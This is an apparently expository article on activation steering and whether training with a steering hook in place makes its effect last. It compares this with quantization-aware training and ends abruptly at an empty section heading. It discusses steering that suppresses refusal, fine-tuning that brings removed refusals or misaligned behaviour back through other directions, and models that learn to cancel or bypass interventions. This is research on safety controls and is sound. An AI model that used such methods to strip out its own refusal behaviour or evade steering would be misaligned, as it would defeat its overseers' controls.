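# Should activation steering be present during training for it to hold afterward?

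## Steering, ablation and three meanings of "hold"

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes while it runs, leaving the stored numbers that training produced unchanged. A developer can use it to make a chatbot more cautious, less flattering or briefer without retraining it. Most steering happens after training, so the model wasn't trained with it. Steering might work better or last longer if it were also present during training, but training adjusts a model to whatever is present, and may do so by cancelling the steering's effect. Engineers who prepare models for low-precision hardware want training to cancel the effect of rounding errors, whereas someone who steers a model usually wants the effect to remain.

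### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights are the stored numbers that training sets. Its activations are temporary numbers that it computes for each text. A forward pass is one run of the model from text to prediction.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that starts as the token's initial representation. Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Since a list of numbers is also a point in a space, we can describe changing an activation as moving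 it in some direction.

The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever is added at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between removes it. A single addition can therefore influence every later layer. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components of trained models clear space in the stream by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. A network that can do this to its own signals could also learn to do it to a signal added from outside, if training favored it.

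### Computing a direction

Steering relies on the observation that many concepts, such as sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. There are exceptions, such as the days of the week, which models seem to arrange in a circle. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering only needs concepts to be linear enough that pushing activations along a direction has a predictable effect.

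The usual way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. To find one for harmlessness, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, took requests such as how to hotwire a car and paired each with one response that declines and one that starts to explain. They recorded the activation at the final token of each response, averaged the two groups separately, and subtracted the average for the responses that explain from the average for those that decline. The result is the steering vector, v.

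In a toy example, each activation has two numbers. Two refusals give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and two compliant answers give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). Then v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4).

The subtraction keeps every difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. If the refusals are also shorter, v points partly towards short answers. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the differences that can enter the vector this way. A common check, used by Jalal-Kamali (2026) in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, is to compare the vector with a random one of equal magnitude. This rules out that any push would have produced the effect, but it doesn't show whether the vector points towards refusal or brevity.

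### Adding a direction and removing one

To steer by addition, the developer replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + cv

where c is the steering strength. A positive c pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative c pushes it away. With c = 0.5, the vector (3, 4) moves an activation of (2, 1) to (3.5, 3).

How far steering moves an activation depends on the length of v as well as on c. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by 5 units. If the developer first scales the vector to length one, giving (0.6, 0.8), the same strength moves it by 1 unit. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) reports that, among the best-known steering methods, one evens out the lengths of vectors for different behaviours and another leaves each vector at its original length. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026)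 scales every vector to length one so that the strength alone determines how far the activation moves. Even then, the effect of a given strength depends on the layer, because activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer and a fixed movement is a smaller change relative to a longer activation.

Ablation removes a direction. It needs a v of length one, and computes

h′ = h − v(v·h)

The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v, and the formula subtracts that multiple of v from h. For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Ablation therefore subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is 0.

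A second activation, (5, 5), shows how the two operations differ in the information they preserve. Addition shifts it by the same (1.5, 2) as the first, so the two activations stay equally far apart. Ablation sends both to (0.8, −0.6) because they differed only along v, and no later layer can recover the difference from that point in the stream. Later layers can still write along v again, so researchers often ablate at every layer.

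Ablation can also be built into the weights. If a layer writes to the stream through a matrix W, replacing W with W − vvᵀW stops the layer from writing along v. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, use this to build steering into a model before release, without adding computation when the model runs. A matrix can't hold a constant addition, because it can only rescale and mix its input. A constant addition needs a bias term, a fixed vector that a layer adds regardless of its input, and many current models have few of these.

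### What training changes

Training changes a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. The developer chooses this measure. The training program computes the gradient, which is how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on answers that a person or another model has already written, making each token of an answer more probable given what came before it. The loss normally covers only the answer, so the model learns to reply and not to imitate the person asking (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the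 rejected one, measuring both probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, called rollouts. A program or a second model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version, samples several rollouts for each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. When every rollout in the group fails, none beats the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt's scores.

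Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. It can be combined with any of these methods. A correction of rank one, the lowest possible rank, has the form baᵀ, so for an input z the layer adds the fixed direction b scaled by aᵀz. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes this as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

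So training can produce something very close to steering, but the two aren't interchangeable. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) analyzes a simplified layer that receives x and adds F(x) to it. Fine-tuning the layer changes only F(x), while steering after the addition acts on the whole sum x + F(x). Doing both at once can produce combinations that neither can produce alone.

When steering is on during training, the loss measures how well the steered model performs, and the gradient shows how to improve the steered model. Neither measures what the model will do once the steering stops. Steering doesn't change the training text in SFT or DPO, but in reinforcement learning, steering the model while it writes its rollouts changes the text it learns from.

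### The hook on and off

The hook is the code that adds or ablates a direction during the forward pass. A developer can switch it on or off independently in training and in use, which gives four cases.

| | Hook off in use | Hook on in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Hook off in training** | *Ordinary model.* A shop fine-tunes a chatbot on its product manuals and runs it as it is. | *Post-hoc steering.* A chat service makes a finished model more cautious when a request looks suspicious. |
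| **Hook on in training** | *Training-only steering.* A company fine-tunes on support transcripts full of flattery, with a hook meant to keep the flattery out of the weights, and then removes the hook. | *Steering throughout.* A provider that plans to offer a cautious mode trains the model with that mode switched on. |

Training-only steering includes preventative steering, in which the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that training shifts the weights less towards that trait. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) instead add a vector that points from the model's own answers towards the reference answers. They add nothing at test time, so any gain must come from the trained weights. Interventions during training can also ablate concepts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*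 (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists both steering and concept ablation among the ways researchers now use a model's internal features in its training.

Steering that is "on" can vary widely in amount. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a hook that adds its vector at one layer and one position, just before the answer. Stickland and colleagues steer at every token and at layers 2 to 22 during inference. During training, they sample a new vector and a random positive or negative strength for each steered batch, and leave some batches unsteered. Their model therefore trains with many vectors, and the one used at inference may not be among them.

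Steering that a developer has folded into the weights fits the grid less neatly. It is on both in use and during any later fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning can change it, unlike a hook, which sits outside the weights.

### Three questions in one

Steering can "hold" in three senses. An experiment that settles one may leave the other two open, so each result has to be checked against all three.

One meaning is that the behaviour lasts after the hook is removed. Post-hoc steering cannot hold in this sense because it never changes the weights, so removing the hook restores the original model exactly. Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility as an advantage. Steering can have a lasting effect only if the weights changed while the hook was on. To measure that effect, the model should be compared with one trained on the same data without a hook, since a comparison with the model before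 training would mix the hook's effect with the data's. The developer does not always want the steered behaviour to last. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for a bad trait during training and hopes the model will show less of the trait afterward.

"Hold" can also mean that steering left in place keeps working after further training. Companies fine-tune models repeatedly, and a vector computed from the old weights may not suit the new ones. Glass and colleagues ask this about folded edits and measure the answer with a preservation score. For an edit that suppresses refusal it is

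P = (R_base − R_after) / (R_base − R_steered)

where R is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Suppose the original model refuses 90% of them, the steered model 10%, and the steered model after fine-tuning 30%. Then P = 60/80 = 0.75, so three quarters of the effect is left. A score of 1 means that all of it survived and 0 that none did. The authors measure the edit itself separately, by checking how much of the removed direction has returned to the weights, because a behaviour could come back by some other route.

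The last meaning of "hold" is that the model keeps its other abilities while steering is left on, which Ostermann and colleagues call specificity. Steering could damage these abilities because, as Stickland and colleagues point out, a steering vector puts the model into internal states that did not occur in training. They check for damage with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and role-play, where another language model judges the answers.

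These aims can conflict, as they do in the method that Stickland and colleagues propose. They train the steered model to give the same answers as the original unsteered one. Taken to its limit, this training would fully preserve the model's other abilities but leave the vector with no effect. To avoid this, they train almost entirely on ordinary questions, in the hope that the vector still works on suspicious ones.

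In the toy example, a model that had learned to ignore the hook in this way might write (−1.5, −2) into the stream whenever the hook adds (1.5, 2). If it still wrote the same amount after the hook was removed, the stream would be shifted by (−1.5, −2) from its starting point, opposite to the direction the developer was steering towards.

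## What a one-parameter model of training predicts

A model compensates for the hook when its weights learn to write the opposite of what the hook adds. A toy model with one trainable number can show when gradient descent produces this compensation. Real networks have billions of weights and break several of the toy model's assumptions, so it is only an illustration, but its predictions are specific enough to check.

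### One shift and one hook

Suppose fine-tuning can change only how far the activations sit along the steering vector. Call this learned shift θ and let it start at 0. During training, a hook adds c. The training data fit best at a total shift of t, so if the answers are full of flattery and the vector points towards flattery, t is positive. The loss is

L = ½(θ + c − t)²

Its gradient is θ + c − t, the gap between the current total and the best one. Each training step closes a small fraction η of the gap:

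θ ← θ − η(θ + c − t)

The steps stop changing θ when θ = t − c. The hook supplies c, and the weights learn the rest. If a hook then adds d in use (with d = 0 if the developer has removed it), the total shift is

t − c + d

The hook therefore affects the final behaviour only through the difference between use and training. With t = 2, the cases are:

| Hook in training (c) | Hook in use (d) | Learned shift (θ) | Total shift in use | Example |
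|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Ordinary fine-tuning on flattering answers |
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | Post-hoc steering against flattery |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Preventative steering |
| +3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Stronger preventative steering |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | 2 | Steering against flattery throughout |
| −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Steering against flattery in training only |

In the fifth row, a vector that would suppress flattery if the developer added it only after training has no effect, because it was also on during training and the weights learned twice as much flattery to compensate. Removing the hook then exposes all of that flattery. Preventative steering uses the same compensation to reduce flattery, and at +3 it leaves the model less flattering than before fine-tuning.

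Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive a similar subtraction for preference training and reinforcement learning. Both usually maximize a reward r minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, each response has log-probability log π₀ + r/β plus a constant, where π₀ is its probability under the starting model. If steering towards a trait already raises a response's log-probability by A, the weights don't have to supply that part, so the effective reward is r minus a multiple of A. The derivation treats the concepts in the reward as independent, but in practice they often weren't. When the authors kept a model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text, its use of emoji and tables often changed too.

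### Checking the formula

A single shift can roughly approximate some fine-tuning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune a single layer of Gemma 3 12B on narrow tasks, such as always choosing the risky option. They recorded what the LoRA added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage. Nearly all the additions lay along one line. A fixed vector extracted from them reproduced some of the fine-tuned behaviour, though less reliably than the LoRA itself.

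The value of t can be estimated before any training, because with θ = 0 the loss is ½(c − t)², which is lowest when the steering strength c equals t. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on malicious answers while varying the strength of a vector for an "evil" persona. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75. The model was also fine-tuned on these answers, once without steering and once with a strength of 2, and the vector was removed afterward. The formula predicts a learned shift of 0.75 without steering and 0.75 − 2 = −1.25 with it, so the ratio of the second to the first should be −1.67. The activations actually moved 5.7 units towards the trait without steering and 7.0 units away from it with steering, a ratio of −1.23. That is close for a one-parameter model, particularly since the estimate of t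 is rough and a value of 0.9 would give −1.22.

The one-parameter model fits behaviour less well. It predicts that any strength above 0.75 would prevent the trait entirely. The language model trained without steering scored about 92 out of 100 for malice, as rated by a judge model. Training at strength 1 lowered the score to 63, and strength 2 lowered it to 33. Strengths of 3 or more prevented the trait almost completely, with a score of 2.8 at strength 9. At strength 2, the activations had moved away from the trait along the vector, but the language model still gave many malicious answers, so part of the trait must have come from something other than this direction.

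### Ablation and the zero gradient

An ablation hook replaces the shift with 0, whatever θ is. The loss becomes ½(0 − t)², which doesn't contain θ, so the gradient is zero and θ stays where it started. Suppose the model already had a shift of 1 before fine-tuning, and again t = 2:

| Ablation in training | Ablation in use | Learned shift (θ) | Total shift in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2 | 2 |
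| Off | On | 2 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 | 1 |
| On | On | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the model hasn't learned any more of the trait, but its initial shift of 1 reappears when the developer removes the hook. Ablation can therefore block learning without removing what was already there. With addition, θ ends at t − c after enough training, wherever it started, so a large enough c can also reduce a trait the model already had.

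The same argument works for a full activation. The hook computes h′ = h − v(v·h). If g is the gradient with respect to h′, the gradient that reaches h is g − v(v·g). Its dot product with v is v·g − v·g = 0, because v has length one. (Rounding also has a zero gradient almost everywhere, which is why quantization-aware training relies on a substitute, the straight-through estimator.)

A zero gradient along v doesn't quite mean that nothing moves along v. Training changes weights, and the same weights affect many directions at once. For a single token, Grant and colleagues approximate the change in an activation after one step of plain gradient descent as

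Δh ≈ −η J Jᵀ ∇h

where ∇h is the gradient with respect to the activation and the matrix J records how the activation responds to each weight. Unless J Jᵀ happens to be a multiple of the identity matrix, a gradient that points away from v can still produce some movement along v. In a real model the gradients at other tokens contribute as well.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on malicious answers and deleted the gradient's component along the "evil" vector after every layer. The malice score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 when the gradient was left intact. This shows that zeroing the gradient along the trait's direction gives almost no protection on its own. The experiment didn't test ablation, because the direction stayed in the forward pass and could still carry the trait. If ablation during training works, it must be because it removes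 the direction from the forward pass.

### How far training gets

The formula t − c + d applies when training continues until the gap closes. If θ starts at 0 and training has closed only a fraction s of the gap, the total shift in use is s(t − c) + d. For the suppressing vector that stays on at −2 throughout, this equals 4s − 2, so the total starts at −2, reaches 0 when half the gap has closed, and ends at 2. A developer who tested the model after a short fine-tune would conclude that steering throughout works well, but more training would undo the suppression. In Grant and colleagues' runs, the gradient along the vector shrank towards zero while the vector stayed on, as expected if a gap is closing.

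Training a model on the outputs of a steered model tests convergence more directly, because the right answer is known. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) fine-tuned a "student" on text from a "teacher", the same model with a steering vector added. The student has no hook, so c = 0 and t is the teacher's steering strength. The student should therefore learn the teacher's vector. With LoRA it did, even when the vector was random and the training text was only number sequences.

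The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. In related runs, a system prompt about loving an animal replaced the vector. Students trained with Adam, which scales the steps for each weight separately, acquired the preference. Students trained with plain gradient descent didn't, though they reached a similar loss. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that θ has reached t along any particular direction. The paper's explanation is that a small share of weights had very large gradients, which dominated the plain updates and left the weak signal along the vector with little effect. Training all the weights instead of a LoRA also made learning of the vector weaker and less consistent.

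The student–teacher result also suggests a way to make steered behaviour persist without the hook. The developer can steer the teacher while it writes the training answers, then train the student on those answers with the hook off. This changes t but leaves c at zero, so training has nothing to compensate for.

### Data that barely depend on the direction

So far the data have had a definite preference about the shift. To let this preference vary in strength, multiply the loss by a constant a:

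L = (a/2)(θ + c − t)²

θ moves more slowly when a is smaller. At a = 0 the loss is the same for every shift, so θ never moves, and the total shift in use is the starting shift plus d. The hook in training then has no lasting effect, and a vector in use has its full effect whether or not it was on during training.

This case is easy to confuse with t = 0, where the data do depend on the direction and fit best when the model stays as it is. At t = 0, even ordinary-looking data can produce a lot of compensation. Suppose a developer fine-tunes on plain, unflattering transcripts with a flattery vector on at +2. The vector pushes the model away from the transcripts, so the weights learn −2 to cancel it, and once the vector is removed the model is less flattering than the transcripts.

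Glass and colleagues wrote steering into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them, and their experiments include something close to each case. About 0.1% of the examples in their supervised data were refusals. Fine-tuning the original models on these data hardly changed how often they refused harmful requests (90% before, 94% after), so in the toy model t was near the starting point. Steering lowered the refusal rate to 6%, and the same fine-tuning then raised it to 61%. They also steered the models towards brevity, which few of the training examples contradicted. Steering cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61, and fine-tuning raised it only to 69.

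The toy model fits the averages better than it fits the individual language models. Three of the five kept all of their brevity, but SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it on the same data. The experiment also didn't vary the share of refusals, so it can't separate the effect of the data from other differences between refusal and brevity.

### Training towards the unsteered model

If the training target is the original model's answers, then t = 0, and training with a fixed c gives θ = −c, which cancels c completely, as described earlier.

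KL-then-steer, the method of Stickland and colleagues, draws the steering strength at random from a range centered on zero. No constant shift can cancel a push that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the best constant θ is 0. The model can still become less sensitive to the direction. Suppose later layers multiply whatever they read along v by a gain g, which starts at 1. Let x be the natural variation along v in ordinary text and k the random steering strength. The original model's response is x and the steered model's is g(x + k), so training minimizes the average of

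(g(x + k) − x)²

The best gain is g = X/(X + K), where X and K are the averages of x² and k². If X = 1 and the strengths are spread evenly between −3 and 3, then K = 3 and g = ¼, so the vector keeps a quarter of its effect. The gain stays above zero because the model uses the direction to process ordinary text. The gain could also differ between kinds of text, which would fit the finding that steering still worked on jailbreak prompts, since training used only ordinary questions.

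A change in gain can also break the prediction in the last row of the first table, that steering against a trait during training doubles it. If the total is g(θ + c), with t = 2 and c = −2, the expected solution is θ = 4 and g = 1, but θ = 0 and g = −1 also works, since (−1)(−2) = 2. Starting from θ = 0 and g = 1, gradient descent with small, equal step sizes reaches the second solution, because (θ + c)² − g² stays at 3 along the path and θ + c therefore can't cross zero to become positive. When the developer removes the hook, the total is 0 instead of 4.

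Real models are unlikely to reverse a direction this completely, but Bhalla and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect when they tried to strengthen refusals. They steered the model while training it on the preferred answers, some of which complied with harmful requests. This worked poorly, and the refusal vector had less influence on the trained model across a range of strengths. Recomputing the vector from the trained model restored only part of its effect. They suggest that the model learned to bypass the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better and weakened the vector's influence less.

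### Later layers and other directions

A hook acts at particular layers and along a particular direction. Let φ be a second learned shift that the hook doesn't act on, either because a later layer adds it or because it lies along another direction with the same effect on behaviour.

With additive steering, the total during training is θ + c + φ, and training brings it to t. The learned part, θ + φ, still equals t − c, so the formula for behaviour still holds even if the weights before the hook are frozen and all the compensation happens in φ. But a researcher who measured only θ would underestimate the compensation or miss it entirely.

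Adding a second shift, φ, changes the outcome for ablation. The hook removes θ but not φ, so φ grows to the full t. With a starting shift of 1 and t = 2, the model ends at 2 with the hook on and at 3 once the developer turns it off, which is more than ordinary training would have produced. Ablating at every layer stops later layers from restoring the direction, but the model can still use a different one.

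Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to find out which of the two routes a model takes. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice raised the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions from 0% to 40%. They identified 20 directions at layer 20 (of 32) that controlled this behaviour and added a penalty whenever fine-tuning strengthened them. Like a hook, this penalty discourages training from using certain directions at one layer. After one epoch, the strongest penalty had cut the harmful share to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were incoherent. With more epochs, the harmful behaviour gradually returned.

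The behaviour also returned when the authors froze every layer after the twentieth, so its return didn't require changes in the later layers. They then took a model in which the behaviour had returned and replaced its layer-20 activations with the original model's at each token it generated. The harmful answers disappeared, so their source was at or before layer 20. The authors searched that layer again and found more directions that could control the behaviour. Penalizing these along with the first 20 directions kept the behaviour lower for longer. At least in this model, the evidence favors the explanation that the behaviour returned through other directions rather than through later layers.

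There may be many such directions. Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector for the same task five times from different random starting points, and the vectors pointed in quite different directions. Many such directions would also explain why Grant and colleagues needed such high strengths to prevent malice, and why refusals came back in Glass and colleagues' models although fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit to the weights. Glass and colleagues did not trace how the refusals returned, but they suspect that the original vector no longer controls them, in which case applying it again would not suppress them.

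## What quantization shows about training with the deployed change in place

The toy model predicts that training will cancel a disturbance present in the forward pass. Engineers have used this effect for nearly a decade to prepare models for quantization, which stores weights at low precision to save memory and time. Rounding the weights disturbs a model's output, much as a hook does, and developers can likewise introduce the rounding during training or only afterward. Researchers have compared the two approaches on large language models at several precisions.

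### Rounding weights to a grid

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Storing it in four bits allows only 16 different values but takes about a quarter of the memory. Yvinec and Culliton (2025) report in *Gemma 3 QAT Models* that four-bit storage shrinks the weights of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 54 GB to 14.1 GB, which fits on one consumer graphics card.

Quantization replaces each weight w with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

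ŵ = s · clip(round(w/s), n, p)

Here s is the spacing, and clip keeps the rounded integer between a lowest value n and a highest value p. A simple rule is to choose s so that the largest weight lands on the last grid point. If the largest weight is 0.7, then s is 0.1 with 4 bits, 0.23 with 3 bits and 0.7 with 2 bits, and a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3, 0.23 or 0, respectively.

One unusually large weight can make rounding less accurate for the others. If the largest weight were 7, the 4-bit spacing would be 1, and every weight between -0.5 and 0.5 would become 0. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) lists such outliers among the common reasons that rounding fails. Developers now often give each group of 128 weights its own spacing, so an outlier affects only its own group.

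### Rounding after training

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. The simplest version, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight separately, ignoring that errors in different weights can add up or cancel out.

Suppose a layer's output is the sum of two weights, 0.65 and 0.55, and each weight must be rounded to a whole number. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 1, so the output changes from 1.2 to 2. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error. Rounding 0.65 up to 1 adds 0.35, so GPTQ lowers the second weight from 0.55 to 0.20 and then rounds it to 0. The output is 1, an error of 0.2 instead of 0.8.

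GPTQ needs sample text to estimate how errors in the weights affect a layer's output. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) describes this as a shift from minimizing error in the weights to minimizing error in the layer's output. GPTQ can therefore compensate for some of the error without further training, but it works on one layer at a time and doesn't measure the effect on the model's final answers.

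### Training with the rounding in place

Quantization-aware training lets the whole network adapt to the rounding. Jacob and colleagues introduced a version for networks that run on phones. They had found that rounding after training worked well enough for large networks but made small ones much less accurate. Applied to weights, the procedure is:

1. Keep a full-precision copy of every weight, often called the master or latent weight.
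2. In each forward pass, round the master weights and compute the loss with the rounded values.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the rounded weights, and use it as a substitute for the gradient with respect to the master weights.
4. Update the master weights, and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, round the master weights one last time and deploy only the rounded ones.

The master weights are necessary because a single training step is usually much smaller than the grid spacing. If the program stored only rounded weights, rounding would erase most updates. The master weights let small updates accumulate until they change the rounded value.

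The substitute in step 3 is necessary because a tiny change to a master weight almost never changes the rounded weight, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator treats rounding as the identity function, which has a gradient of 1. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call the estimator clearly biased. It has the right sign with a single layer, but this isn't guaranteed with more layers.

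### A weight that never settles

Take a single weight that starts at 0.2, a grid with spacing 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. The best value is 0.6, so the loss is ½(ŵ − 0.6)². The weight rounds to 0 and the true gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent would leave it at 0.2 forever. The substitute gradient is ŵ − 0.6 = −0.6, which raises the master weight by 0.06 per step. After five steps it reaches the rounding threshold at 0.5 (here, halves round up):

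| Step | Master weight | Rounded weight | Substitute gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.54 | 1 | +0.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.4 |

From step 5 on, the weight repeats a cycle of five steps. It rounds to 1 in three of them and to 0 in two, so the rounded weight averages 0.6, the ideal weight. But the deployed model uses a single value. If training stops at step 6, that value is 0, with a loss of 0.18. Rounding the ideal weight directly would have given 1, with a loss of 0.08.

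For a single weight, then, quantization-aware training is no better than rounding afterward and may be worse. It helps when weights can make up for each other's errors. Starting from 0.65 and 0.55 in the earlier example, the same procedure soon settles into a cycle in which the rounded weights are 1 and 0, the solution GPTQ produced, in four steps out of five. In every fifth step, the second weight rounds to 1 instead.

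*Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a one-weight problem of this kind and shows that the weight oscillates at any learning rate. A lower rate makes the swings smaller but no less frequent. The same behaviour appeared in MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, trained with 3-bit weights. At the end of training, about 5% of its weights were still oscillating, and it classified 65.0% of test images correctly, compared with 71.7% at full precision.

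Most of that loss came from batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output using averages recorded during training. The oscillating weights had corrupted these averages, and recomputing them raised accuracy to 69.5%. Current language models mostly use normalization that doesn't store averages, so they should avoid this part of the problem. Freezing weights that oscillated too often raised accuracy further, to 70.3%, which suggests that the oscillation had also interfered with learning.

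Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, argue that oscillation can also help. They added a loss term that deliberately causes it, and on two image classifiers this matched the accuracy of quantization-aware training at 3 bits and above. The two findings may be compatible, because Nagel and colleagues got worse results when they froze too many weights early in training, and their best schedule froze most of them near the end. Movement between grid points may help the network find a good combination of weights early on and do harm only if it continues.

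### When the substitute gradient works

Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that a substitute gradient can reliably lower the loss in one simple setting, a two-layer network with activations rounded to 0 or 1 and random inputs from a normal distribution. For any one input, the true gradient for the first layer is zero almost everywhere. But the loss averaged over all inputs changes smoothly with the weights, so the substitute can be compared with the true gradient of that average.

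They compared three substitutes for the gradient of the rounding. The first treats the rounding as the identity everywhere. The second lets the gradient through only where the input to the rounding is positive, and the third only where that input is between 0 and 1. With either of the last two, small enough steps always lower the average loss, and training converges to a point where the true gradient is zero. The identity version lacks this guarantee because its gradient stays nonzero near some local minima and keeps moving the weights away from them. In their experiments with deeper image classifiers, the first two versions could both move a network from a good solution to a clearly worse one, and the third worked best.

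The proof covers only rounded activations. When the weights are rounded, averaging over inputs doesn't smooth the loss, and the one-weight example shows that training may never settle. The evidence for quantization-aware training of language models is therefore mainly experimental.

### Results by bit width

Rounding to 8 bits after training loses very little accuracy, which Nagel and colleagues treated as established in 2022. Rounding to 4 bits after training also usually works if only the weights are rounded. *ScaleBITS* (2026) reports that post-training methods perform well at about 4 bits and lose significant accuracy below that. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found 4-bit weights nearly lossless, even on reasoning tests. When they also rounded the activations to 4 bits, post-training methods lost much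 more accuracy.

At 3 and 2 bits, Lv and colleagues compared GPTQ with a training procedure that starts from the GPTQ weights, trains the rounded model to match the original model's output probabilities, and finishes with reinforcement learning. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, solved in mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (LiveCodeBench):

| Weights | Method | Mathematics | Programming |
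|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Original model | 95.3 | 48.4 |
| 3 bits | GPTQ | 90.1 | 20.8 |
| 3 bits | Quantization-aware training | 93.5 | 38.1 |
| 2 bits | GPTQ | 4.8 | 0 |
| 2 bits | Quantization-aware training | 78.3 | 0 |

At 3 bits, the choice of rounding method mattered more for mathematics than training did. Without training, the model solved 1.4% of the mathematics problems with round-to-nearest and 90.1% with GPTQ, though GPTQ also used a more flexible grid, which may explain part of the gap. At 2 bits, only training restored the mathematics, and nothing restored the programming. The training problems were all mathematical, so training seems to have restored mainly the skill it covered. Some of the gain could also come from the extra practice, which the original model didn't receive.

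*ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) evaluated LLaMA-3 8B at 2 bits on five multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning and knowledge. The original model averaged 74.6%, and the quantization-aware version averaged 71.2%. GPTQ, a post-training method, averaged 35.9%, about what guessing would give. Another post-training method, AQLM, reached 64.1% by encoding weights in groups of 16 instead of one at a time. So quantization-aware training isn't the only way to keep a model usable at 2 bits, although *ScaleBITS* notes that such encodings are slower and more complicated to decode.

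*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says the approach gives low-bit models accuracy comparable to the originals'. That fits the multiple-choice results at 2 bits but not the reasoning results, where Qwen3-4B lost 17 points in mathematics and all of its programming ability.

Several laboratories train models for 4-bit rounding even though rounding afterward often works. Yvinec and Culliton trained Gemma 3 for about 5,000 steps with the rounding in place, which reduced the damage 4-bit rounding did to its text prediction by 54%. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* (2026) describes post-training quantization as already effective and the trained versions as better still. Moonshot gave a stronger reason in its announcement of Kimi K2 Thinking: models that reason at length often lose substantial performance when quantized. This conflicts with the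 near-lossless 4-bit results of Lv and colleagues, who tested much smaller models. Moonshot's later *Kimi K3*, with 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses quantization-aware training, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, also uses it at 4 bits.

### How much of the training needs the rounding

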